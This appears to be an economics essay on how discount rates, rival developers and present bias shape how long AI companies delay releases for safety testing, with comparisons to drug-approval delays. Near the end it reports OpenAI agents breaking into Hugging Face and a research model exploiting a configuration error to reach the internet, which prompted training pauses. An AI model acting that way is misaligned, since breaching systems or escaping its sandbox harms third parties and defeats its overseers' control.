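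Surveys suggest that managers feel pressure to look good in the short run. In a 2005 study by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 78% of the more than 400 executives surveyed admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014), in a survey for the consultancy McKinsey and a Canadian pension fund, found that 79% of executives and directors felt the most pressure to deliver results within two years or less. In a later survey, FCLTGlobal's *Rising to the challenge*, 65% said short-term pressure had increased since 2013. However, FCLTGlobal campaigns for long-term investing, and executives may find it convenient to blame investors for their own decisions.

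There is also evidence against short-termism. In the survey by Poterba and Summers, 81% of chief executives said they had never turned down a profitable investment for fear of the stock market's reaction, and fewer than 1% said they did so frequently. Yet the same executives said they would increase long-term investment by an average of 21% if the market valued it properly, and Poterba and Summers warn that these answers seem inconsistent. Credit Suisse (2014) argued in a bank research note that short-termism is very hard to prove and that the evidence does not support many of its supposed symptoms.

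Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter before investors valued it at more than $1 trillion. They must have been counting on profits many years away. This is evidence against the idea that investors ignore the distant future, but it fits Stein's model, in which current figures strongly affect the price because investors use them to predict distant profits.

### Founders who change their minds

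A founder who controls a company brings personal impatience to the decision, and that impatience may not be constant. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2006) models entrepreneurs with present bias, who give extra weight to anything they receive right away. They discount all payoffs at an ordinary rate, then multiply every payoff beyond the present by a further factor δ < 1.

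Suppose a founder can release a system now for an expected $100 million, or test it for three months and expect $105 million. At a discount rate of 8% a year, testing is worth $103 million today, so a founder without present bias would test. With a present-bias factor of δ = 0.9, testing is worth only $92.7 million, and the founder releases immediately. A year earlier, both payoffs would have been in the future, so the factor of 0.9 would have applied to both. The founder would have chosen to test then, and might have sincerely promised to do so.

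Grenadier and Wang study an entrepreneur who can pay a fixed cost at any time to invest in a project whose value rises and falls at random. Waiting is useful because the value may rise, and in typical versions of the model without present bias, people wait until the payoff is at least double the cost. If the project pays a single lump sum, present-biased entrepreneurs invest earlier than people without the bias. Those who know about their bias invest earliest, because they expect to invest too early later on, which makes keeping the option open less valuable to them. Naive entrepreneurs believe they will stick to their plans, so they wait longer than those who know about their bias.

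The result is reversed when the project pays an income over many years. Present-biased entrepreneurs then invest later than others, because they would bear the cost now and they undervalue future income. Grenadier and Wang expect builders who sell their buildings at once to contribute more to bursts of overbuilding than developers who keep them and collect rent.

A founder who plans to sell shares soon after a release has the same reason to hurry as the builder who sells. A founder who will keep the shares for years has less reason, since a delay postpones only a small part of the income. The comparison with landlords is imperfect, since landlords wait because they have not yet paid for construction, whereas a developer with a finished system has already paid most of the cost.

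Grenadier and Wang think individuals and small partnerships are more prone to present bias than professionally managed firms, though they note that little research has tested this. A founder with the bias is more likely to keep a promise to test carefully if somebody else can enforce it. A founder who recognised the bias might welcome such enforcement, because it would protect the original plan.

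### The timetables of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent 2026 preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI might wait in the hope of a higher valuation. In September its head, Sam Altman, moved the date to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

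Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to raise money privately and hoped to finish before Anthropic's listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). It did not finish in time. By 1 December it had cut the amount it sought from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives these figures and puts the IPO in the first half of 2027.

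Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and a public version on 26 October, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported in October that the company had pushed back its IPO plans. It sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO so far, and a private sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion.

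Both companies moved their listings by months, so a listing date is not a fixed deadline. A developer with enough money can postpone its listing and finish testing, although OpenAI's smaller fundraising targets show that investors may offer less later.

Anthropic's shareholders still face sale dates after its listing. Most of the earlier shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027. The co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company have to wait up to 365 days. The Tech Portal reports exceptions covering about 3.6 billion shares, which include letting employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. These exceptions spread out the selling, so no single date matters as much as in the example. But employees planning to sell in May would still have a personal reason to dislike a delay that moved a major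 release from April to June.

Anthropic has enough cash to get through a delay of a few weeks. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the IPO, and owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months under its contracts for computing power and other purchases. Its total commitments come to about $895.4 billion, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, which gives it a reason to hurry even if its managers and shareholders are patient. A long interruption would matter much more than a short one.

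### Rules meant to lengthen horizons

Anthropic's legal structure limits the power of impatient shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Investors who bought shares in the IPO cannot outvote either group, so they could not replace the board for delaying a product.

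On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting rules make this promise more credible than it would be at an ordinary listed company, where shareholders could remove him, but they don't force him to keep it. The contracts for computing power also remain in place, and shareholders can still sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive to raise money.

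The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. This reduces their personal gain from a high share price on a particular day, although they may want a high price to benefit the causes they support.

Investors might demand a higher return from a company that can put its public purpose ahead of their profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value Anthropic's shares at a discount for this reason. The company sold them above its original price range of $70 to $78, so any discount was too small to spoil the sale. A higher required return would also add little to the cost of a safety delay. If investors required 13% a year instead of 12%, a three-month wait would reduce the present value of the prize by 3.0% instead of 2.8%.

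## How a rival's possible arrival adds to the discount rate

A required return of 10% or even 30% a year seldom makes a short delay expensive, but a rival can. Suppose a rival may finish first and take the whole prize, and the hazard rate of this is a constant h a year. Multiplying the prize's present value by the chance that it is still there after d years gives

V × e^(−rd) × e^(−hd) = V × e^(−(r + h)d)

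The developer therefore treats waiting exactly as if its discount rate were r + h. This sum is the effective discount rate.

If the discount rate r is 10% a year and the rival's arrival rate h is 1 a year, so that the rival takes a year to arrive on average, waiting three months reduces the prize's value by 24%, compared with 2.5% without a rival.

| Average time until the rival arrives | Hazard rate a year | Cost of three months at r = 0 | At r = 10% | At r = 30% |
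|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 0% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 11.8% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| 1 year | 1 | 22.1% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| 6 months | 2 | 39.3% | 40.8% | 43.7% |

Once the rival is about a year away, it hardly matters whether the developer is perfectly patient or as demanding as a venture capitalist.

In the testing example, where three or four months of work halve a 10% danger, a developer with no rival does no testing if its discount rate exceeds 22%. With a rival, that limit applies to r + h, the discount rate plus the rival's annual arrival rate. A perfectly patient developer therefore does no testing if it expects the rival within about 4.5 years. The first month of testing raises the expected prize by 1.7%, but a rival four years away on average has a 2.1% chance of arriving in that month. A developer that discounts at 10% does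 no testing if it expects the rival within about eight years. If it expects the rival in ten years, its best delay is 17 days, compared with four and a half months if it had no rival.

The limit is less strict if a disaster would also make the developer lose an amount equal to the prize. In that case, a perfectly patient developer keeps testing until the rival is two years away.

The formula assumes that the rival takes everything, that it is equally likely to arrive in any month, and that releasing first makes the prize safe. If the developer knew that the rival would arrive in exactly six months, waiting five months would carry no risk and waiting seven would lose everything. The rival's arrival would then set a deadline instead of adding to the discount rate.

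### Rivals that choose how fast to work

The hazard rate depends on how hard the rival works, and the rival faces the same threat from the developer. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models this race with several identical firms that gather knowledge about a possible invention. The faster a firm gathers knowledge, the higher its hazard rate of success, but doubling the speed quadruples the cost per year. The winner gets a large prize, and the others get a smaller one, or nothing, for imitating the invention. All firms give up after a fixed date.

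Reinganum sets the prize in present value, so that it is worth the same today whenever a firm wins it. She does this deliberately, so that the only danger in being slow is that a rival may succeed first. The discount rate applies only to research costs. If it is zero and losers get nothing, her solution gives each of n firms a hazard rate of success of

2a(n − 1) / (2n − 1 − e^(−a(n − 1)T))

where T is the number of years left and a is larger when the prize is larger or the research easier.

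With a = 1 and ten years left, each of two firms has a hazard rate of 0.67 a year. A firm with the same costs and prize but no rival would have a rate of 0.17. It would spread its research over the ten years because slower work costs less and nobody else can take the prize. Adding one competitor therefore makes a perfectly patient firm work about four times as fast. With five firms, each has a hazard rate of 0.89, so each faces a combined rate of about 3.6 from the other four.

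The pace of the race depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, so anything that narrows that difference reduces h. If imitators could collect half the prize, for example, the rate for each of two firms would fall from 0.67 to about 0.33. Even if imitation paid as well as winning, the firms would still do some research, because they could not rely on anyone else to succeed before the final date.

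In Reinganum's model, firms do not respond to one another's progress. She assumes that each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to complete the invention, so a firm with years of research behind it is no closer to success than a beginner. A firm that slowed down for safety would not change its rival's pace. She notes that this result would not hold under other assumptions about research. It is a poor description of AI development, where a company can see how good its competitors' latest systems are.

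### Preemption and the value of waiting

In a 1985 article, Drew Fudenberg, who later co-wrote *Racing to Ruin*, and Jean Tirole studied how firms respond to rivals when deciding when to adopt a new technology. If the first adopter earns more than the second, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. Each expects this of its rival, so it plans to adopt earlier still. The first adoption date gets earlier until going first is worth no more than going second, an outcome they called rent equalisation.

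*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) adds uncertainty about the prize. Two firms can each start a research project that costs 1 to set up and 0.4 a year to run, and has a 20% yearly hazard rate of success. The first to succeed gets a patent whose value rises and falls at random. Both firms discount at 5%.

A firm on its own would break even if it started when the patent was worth 3.25. It does better to wait until the patent is worth 5.20, because it can then avoid a project whose prize is about to shrink. With a rival, one of the firms starts at 3.48. The fear of preemption removes most of the value of waiting, although neither firm is less patient than before.

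The r + h formula applies to the follower, the firm that starts later. The leader may make the discovery while the follower waits, so the follower discounts at 5% plus 20%. Weeds calls the sum an "augmented discount rate" and notes that it appears in many earlier models of research. Yet the follower starts only when the patent is worth 5.25, slightly later than a firm with no rival would. The leader's head start makes waiting riskier, but it also makes the research less attractive, since the follower may pay for a project and still lose. A high effective discount rate makes a developer hurry only if moving now would secure the prize, which is roughly true of releasing a finished system but much less true of starting a research project.

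Weeds also found that rivalry can make both firms wait longer. If the patent's value is twice as volatile, a lone firm starts when that value reaches 8.12, while two rivals can both wait until it reaches 10.6. They need no agreement to do this. Neither gains by starting earlier, because the other would follow at once and both would have to pay for a race. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody begins the sprint.

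Mutual delay is fragile, however, because with the same figures there is another equilibrium in which one firm starts at 4.11 only for fear that the other will. Following an argument by Fudenberg and Tirole, Weeds expects firms to choose mutual delay because both do better, but a firm that doubts its rival will wait might not risk it. Mutual delay is also less likely when research leads quickly to a discovery. Surprisingly, a higher discount rate makes it more likely. A higher rate lowers the present value of a later project's cost, which makes postponing it more attractive, and in her calculations this outweighs the wish to have the prize sooner.

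Two laboratories deciding when to begin an expensive training run resemble Weeds's firms, since each can respond if the other begins. But once their systems are finished, the first to release may take the whole prize. The rival would then have no time to respond, so neither laboratory would keep delaying.

There is little evidence on how much preemption shortens real research. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) knew of no systematic measurements when they wrote *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*. In their model, a firm that has made a breakthrough can keep improving it before applying for a patent, but doesn't know whether a rival has made the same breakthrough. They chose the model's parameters to match the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s.

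In this calibration, the best research time for society is 43% longer than the time firms take. The innovations they patent are worth 62% of what they would be with the best timing. If weaker patents reduced the number of competitors from four to two, the figure would rise to 87%. But Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how much a new seed improves with further research. They inferred this from research times and rates of return, so the 43% depends on the model being right.

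### When a disaster would hit both rivals

The models so far leave out harm to the loser beyond missing the prize. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players race to deploy AGI, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it. The first to deploy pays a cost I. If the system is safe, the leader gets a share 1 − S of the prize V and the follower gets S. If the system is unsafe, which has probability q, each loses D. The expected payoffs are

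Leader: (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qD − I

Follower: (1 − q)SV − qD

The expected loss from a disaster, qD, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − q)(1 − 2S))

and the size of the disaster does not appear. But leading is worth more than nothing only if

V > (I + qD) / ((1 − q)(1 − S))

For prizes between these two limits, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

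Suppose deployment costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each player $100 billion, and the follower wins nothing. Each player would rather lead than follow for any prize above $1.1 billion, though deployment is profitable only for prizes above $12.2 billion. The suicide region lies between these two limits, where players race to deploy even though they expect to lose money. With a prize of $5 billion, the leader expects to lose $6.5 billion and the follower $10 billion. If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, the upper limit rises to $112 billion but the lower one stays at $1.1 billion, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

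Tan says that this cancellation holds "regardless of players' discount rates or patience levels". That is true of his comparison only because both payoffs arrive at the same moment, so discounting reduces them in the same proportion, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Tan acknowledges that he compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, and he leaves the best time to deploy for later research. In his comparison, if one player does not deploy, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at that same moment, and neither player can wait and release a safer one.

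The testing example makes it possible to add the missing choice. Suppose the rival's system is always as dangerous as the developer's, the rival releases it at hazard rate h, and releasing costs nothing. If p is the present danger and testing reduces it at rate k, a short wait is worthwhile when

pk(V + D) + rpD > (r + h)(1 − p)V

The left side is the gain from making a disaster less likely and from putting it off. The right side is the loss from receiving the prize later or losing it to the rival. Part of Tan's result still holds, since h does not multiply D, because a disaster caused by the rival would be no worse than one caused by the developer. But D matters, because waiting makes the developer's own release safer.

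With p = 10%, k = 2 and h = 1, a perfectly patient developer waits if its loss from a disaster would exceed 3.5 times the prize. At a discount rate of 10%, the threshold is 3.8 times the prize. Patience makes little difference here, as Tan claims, but the size of the disaster matters a great deal. At h = 5, the threshold is about 21 times the prize, and it keeps growing as h rises. Tan's conclusion that no disaster is large enough to deter deployment therefore applies to the last stage of a race, when the rival could release at any moment.

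Tan's main remedies change the payoffs. If the two players shared the prize equally, neither would gain by leading. Tan also proposes that the leader deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both players. Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

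Monitoring would instead affect the hazard rate. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was years from success, the developer could weigh safety against delay almost as if it were alone. But the developer might rush to release first if inspectors found that the rival was nearly ready, so Tan wants to combine monitoring with sharing the prize.

### How quickly AI developers lose the lead

Recent rankings of AI systems offer a rough way to estimate h. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into an index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median stay at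 the top was about seven weeks.

If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, half of all leads end within 0.693/h years. A median lead of seven weeks therefore implies a hazard rate of about 5.2 a year, or a 35% chance of losing the lead in any given month. If losing the lead meant losing the prize, waiting three months would reduce its expected value by nearly three quarters, and hardly any safety test would be worth the delay.

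This estimate is too high for two reasons. The ranking counts models, so a model's stay at the top also ends when its own company releases a better one. According to The Decoder, the improvements from one leader to the next have also become smaller, so a new leader may be only slightly better.

A developer that loses first place does not immediately lose its customers, and it can regain the lead with its next model. Companies can evidently build very large businesses without holding the lead for long. Anthropic's revenue reached about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, after more than two years in which no model had stayed in first place for much more than three months.

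Suppose a developer loses a fraction f of its remaining prize each time a rival overtakes it while it waits. Its effective discount rate is then r + fh, where r is the ordinary discount rate and h is the rate at which rivals overtake it. If h = 5, f = 2% and r = 10%, the effective rate is 20%, and the best delay in the testing example is 17 days. If f is 1%, the best delay is about two months. Testing stops being worthwhile when f exceeds about 2.4%. The best delay depends much more on f than on r, and a ranking of abilities gives no information about f. For an ordinary product upgrade, f might be close to zero. If one company were about to build a system that could rapidly improve itself, its rivals might estimate that f is close to 1.

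Other comparisons suggest a slower race. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Treating seven months as the average time until a rival arrives would give h = 1.7 per year, and a 35% chance of losing the lead in three months. But the four-month minimum makes a rival's arrival more like an event with a known date than one with a constant hazard. If that pattern continues, the leading American developer could wait three months with little risk of a Chinese rival overtaking it, though another American developer might.

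Closed models have a narrower lead over "open-weight" models, which can be downloaded freely. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the developer of a closed model waits four months, customers may be able to get something similar without paying it, even if no other company has won the prize first.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

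Some developers' safety policies take rivals' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous systems. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

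The clause takes effect only after a rival's release, so OpenAI could not use it to skip safeguards merely because it feared that a rival would release first. It also makes strict rules easier to adopt, because the company would not have to keep to them after a careless rival had moved ahead. But OpenAI itself judges whether relaxing its requirements would add much risk, and it may more easily conclude that it would not once a dangerous system is already in use.

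Anthropic went further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, originally required it to pause training if its systems became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause requirement in February and included an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also includes the appendix.

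GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's reasoning that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Tan's model includes a version of this argument. If a player thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has 15%, a shared loss of $100 billion no longer cancels out when the player compares coming first with coming second. Coming second adds $5 billion to the player's expected loss. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it makes the player keener to go first the worse the disaster would be.

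The argument for racing holds only if the company really is safer than its rivals. If each rival believes this about itself, they will all race. The argument also requires that a delay would make the company lose influence, not just its rank. Being second for seven weeks would hardly stop Anthropic from doing safety research, though falling a year behind might.

Both companies have since slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company was holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements slowed releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At h = 5.2, a six-week delay would carry a 45% chance of losing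 the lead. Anthropic's shares were nonetheless up about 8% in early trading that day. Investors who thought the risk was that high would probably have sold, but many things move a share price in a day, and some investors may already have known about the delay.

The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Dario Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking on its own. The company's shorter wait may partly reflect fear of rivals.

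OpenAI has made a similar case for common rules. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it proposed requiring every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. A rule that left out even one serious competitor, perhaps in another country, would leave part of the hazard in place.

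## What months of delay have cost in money

Companies may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, a rule similar to the one OpenAI has proposed for AI. Because every company has to wait, the industry has spent decades estimating what waiting costs. The United States has a market in which companies pay to shorten the wait.

### A market price for four months

A company that wins approval for a treatment for a rare childhood disease, or for certain tropical diseases, can receive a priority review voucher from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the holder uses the voucher on a different drug, the FDA aims to review that drug in six months instead of the usual ten. The holder can also sell the voucher, and buyers can resell it until someone uses it. The voucher shortens the FDA's review but not the company's trials, so a buyer is paying only for time, with no reduction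 in safety testing.

Gilead, an early buyer, paid $125 million for a priority review voucher, according to RAPS's *Gilead makes record setting purchase*. Prices later rose to $350 million and then fell to around $150 million, according to BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026). They have since recovered. A subsidiary of Fortress Biotech agreed to sell a voucher for $205 million in February 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month*. Rocket Pharmaceuticals got $180 million in April, which Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* attributed to high demand for quick reviews. In October, Ultragenyx (2026) announced a sale for $203 million.

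At these prices, each month saved costs between $45 million and $51 million, or roughly $1.6 million a day. That is much more than a month is worth for an average drug. Nobody would pay $200 million to speed up a drug that earns $50 million a year, so the buyers are companies with unusually valuable products. For those products, a month may be worth more than the price, because a buyer never pays more than the time is worth to it and often pays less. The six-month review is also only a target. The FDA can miss it or reject the drug, and a company would presumably pay more for a guaranteed saving of four months.

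Part of a voucher's price reflects competition rather than impatience. The head of the company that sold to Gilead said that a buyer might be behind in a race and want to catch up, or might be ahead and not want a competitor "to hop on a faster bus". A buyer that is ahead might pay for a voucher it hardly needs. It would be paying to reduce the hazard of losing the prize, which even a perfectly patient company might do.

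The number of vouchers on sale also affects their price. Congress let the scheme for childhood diseases lapse in December 2024 and renewed it in February 2026. Lawyers suggested that the lapse could raise the value of the vouchers for tropical diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*. But prices stayed near $200 million for months after the renewal, so the lapse probably explains little of the rise.

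### Late profits and lost profits

A late approval postpones a drug's profits. It can also eliminate some of them, because the patent expires on the same date no matter when sales begin. The discount rate measures only the loss from postponement.

Suppose a drug earns a steady π dollars a year in profit until its patent expires in T years, when cheap copies take the whole market. If approval comes d years late, the company loses, in present value,

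π × (1 − e^(−rd))/r

Whatever the discount rate, the cost of a short delay is close to πd, the profit the drug would have earned during the wait. A four-month delay to a drug that earns $600 million a year costs about $200 million, which is also the going price of a voucher.

If the government extended the patent by four months to make up for the delay, the company would earn the same profits four months later and lose money only through discounting. That loss would be a share 1 − e^(−rT) of the original loss. The remaining share, e^(−rT), comes from the four months of sales lost when the patent expires, measured at today's value. The table shows this split for the drug earning $600 million a year, with twelve years of patent left.

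| Discount rate | Cost of a four-month delay | Share due to receiving profits later | Share due to the fixed patent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | $200 million | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | $198 million | 45% | 55% |
| 10% | $197 million | 70% | 30% |
| 20% | $193 million | 91% | 9% |

A patient company and an impatient one would therefore pay almost the same for a voucher. The patient company would pay to avoid losing sales twelve years from now, while the impatient one would pay mainly to get its first sales sooner.

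Sales of real drugs usually start low and climb for years, so the months lost at the end of the patent are among those with the highest sales, and the fixed patent date makes a delay cost more than the table suggests. But American law can restore up to five years of the patent time that testing and review use up, which makes the date less fixed. If the law restored all of the lost time, a drug would have to be worth about $6 billion, at a discount rate of 10%, for a four-month delay to cost $200 million.

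### What a day of delay costs an ordinary drug

For thirty years people in the drug industry said that each day of delay cost $4 million to $5 million in sales. That figure dates from 1993 and is the yearly revenue of a typical best-selling drug divided by 365. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, replaced it with an average over 645 drugs launched since 2000. They divided each drug's total sales by the number of days since its launch and got an average of about $800,000 a day, or $24 million a month. Blood and heart drugs had the highest medians among the fields they examined, at $1.3 million and $1.4 million a day.

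A year earlier, the same researchers had published a lower estimate of about $500,000 per lost day, in *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2024). It may be lower because the earlier paper left out drugs whose sales were more than two standard deviations from the average, a step described in Healthcare Economist's *Time is money* (2024). Both papers count 645 drugs, though, so this may not be the whole explanation. A few drugs with very high sales have a large effect on the average, so a company planning a delay would do better to use a forecast for its own drug.

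Both papers also find that average sales per day fall by $80,000 to $100,000 with each later year of launch. Smith and colleagues link this to the shift towards treatments for rare diseases. Some of the decline may come from the method, because the sales data for a drug launched in 2020 cover only its early, slow years, while the data for one launched in 2002 also include its best years.

These estimates measure sales rather than profit and are not discounted. A day's average sales is a fair measure of what a day's delay costs if the patent's expiry date is fixed and the drug is cheap to make. If the expiry date moved with the launch, the company would recover most of those sales later. Running a trial in the middle or late stages of testing costs about $40,000 a day, far less than the lost sales.

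Discounting matters much more in estimates of what a new drug costs to develop, because companies spend the money many years before they sell anything. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimates that companies spend an average of $1,395 million for each drug that wins approval, including spending on drugs that fail. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 10.5% a year after inflation, raises the total to $2,558 million. That forgone return makes up about 45% of the total.

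IntuitionLabs' *What It Actually Costs to Bring a Drug to Market* (2026) compares that total with the $879 million estimated in a study for the US health department. The two estimates differ by a factor of three, but waiting accounts for nearly the same share of each. In the government study, the cost of capital makes up 41% of the total.

The share of the total due to waiting depends heavily on the discount rate. At the 2016 study's rate of 10.5%, the total is the same as if companies had spent all the money about six years before approval. At 5%, those six years would add only about a third to the spending, and waiting would account for about a quarter of the total.

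Careful testing accounts for only part of the 45%. Much of the time goes on laboratory work and on waiting to see whether patients get better, which a company would have to do even if it cared only about whether the drug worked. The figure also doesn't measure what another month would cost a company with a finished drug, since the company can't recover its past spending whether it waits or not. If an average new drug is worth roughly what it cost to develop, a month's wait at 10.5% a year costs $21 million. That is close to the $15 million to $24 million in monthly sales that the two papers on delay imply, although sales are not the same as value.

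### How long AI developers have tested

No regulator makes AI developers wait, so they largely choose how long to spend on testing. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. At a discount rate of 10%, a six-month wait reduces a product's value by 4.9%. OpenAI still kept its lead, as GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release.

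OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its o1 series for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, and that some people testing the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

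Both accounts may be true. A test that runs overnight on a thousand computers can replace weeks of manual work, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. A week of testing by the same methods would have missed them.

The reported times are also hard to compare, because six months of safety work by OpenAI's own staff differs from six months of access for outsiders, and testing done during a model's training may not delay its release at all. The trend towards shorter tests is fairly clear, but nobody can convert it into months of delay saved. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that new models could come too quickly to leave enough time to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

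### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. When the post appeared on 18 August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has stressed that the pause did not halt all research.

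The post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. The only expense it quantifies is monitoring the models, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is mostly an expense rather than a delay, and it would be as large for a patient company as for an impatient one. It causes delay only if the company is short of computing power and has to take it from research.

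A second pause followed on 20 September. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It restarted them 11 days later, on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported. Since then it has trained them without a live internet connection. In the same weeks the company called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, and it was still withholding the model in November.

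The training pauses had no visible effect on revenue at the time. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That quarter included the summer pause and nearly all of the September one. This is weak evidence that pausing is cheap, because a company earns its revenue from models it has already released. Any loss from a pause in training would come months later, when the next model was released late.

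OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Withholding the model may explain the stall, since it would have gone on sale in October.

It fits other explanations equally well. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged clearly the best model available. OpenAI had also cut its prices by 80% in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Lower prices may attract customers but bring in less from each. Isolating the effect of the withheld model would require comparing OpenAI with an otherwise identical company that had released it. Anthropic is a poor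 substitute because customers who leave one of the two companies often go to the other. Customers lost by OpenAI would therefore improve Anthropic's results, and the gap between the two companies' results would overstate the damage.

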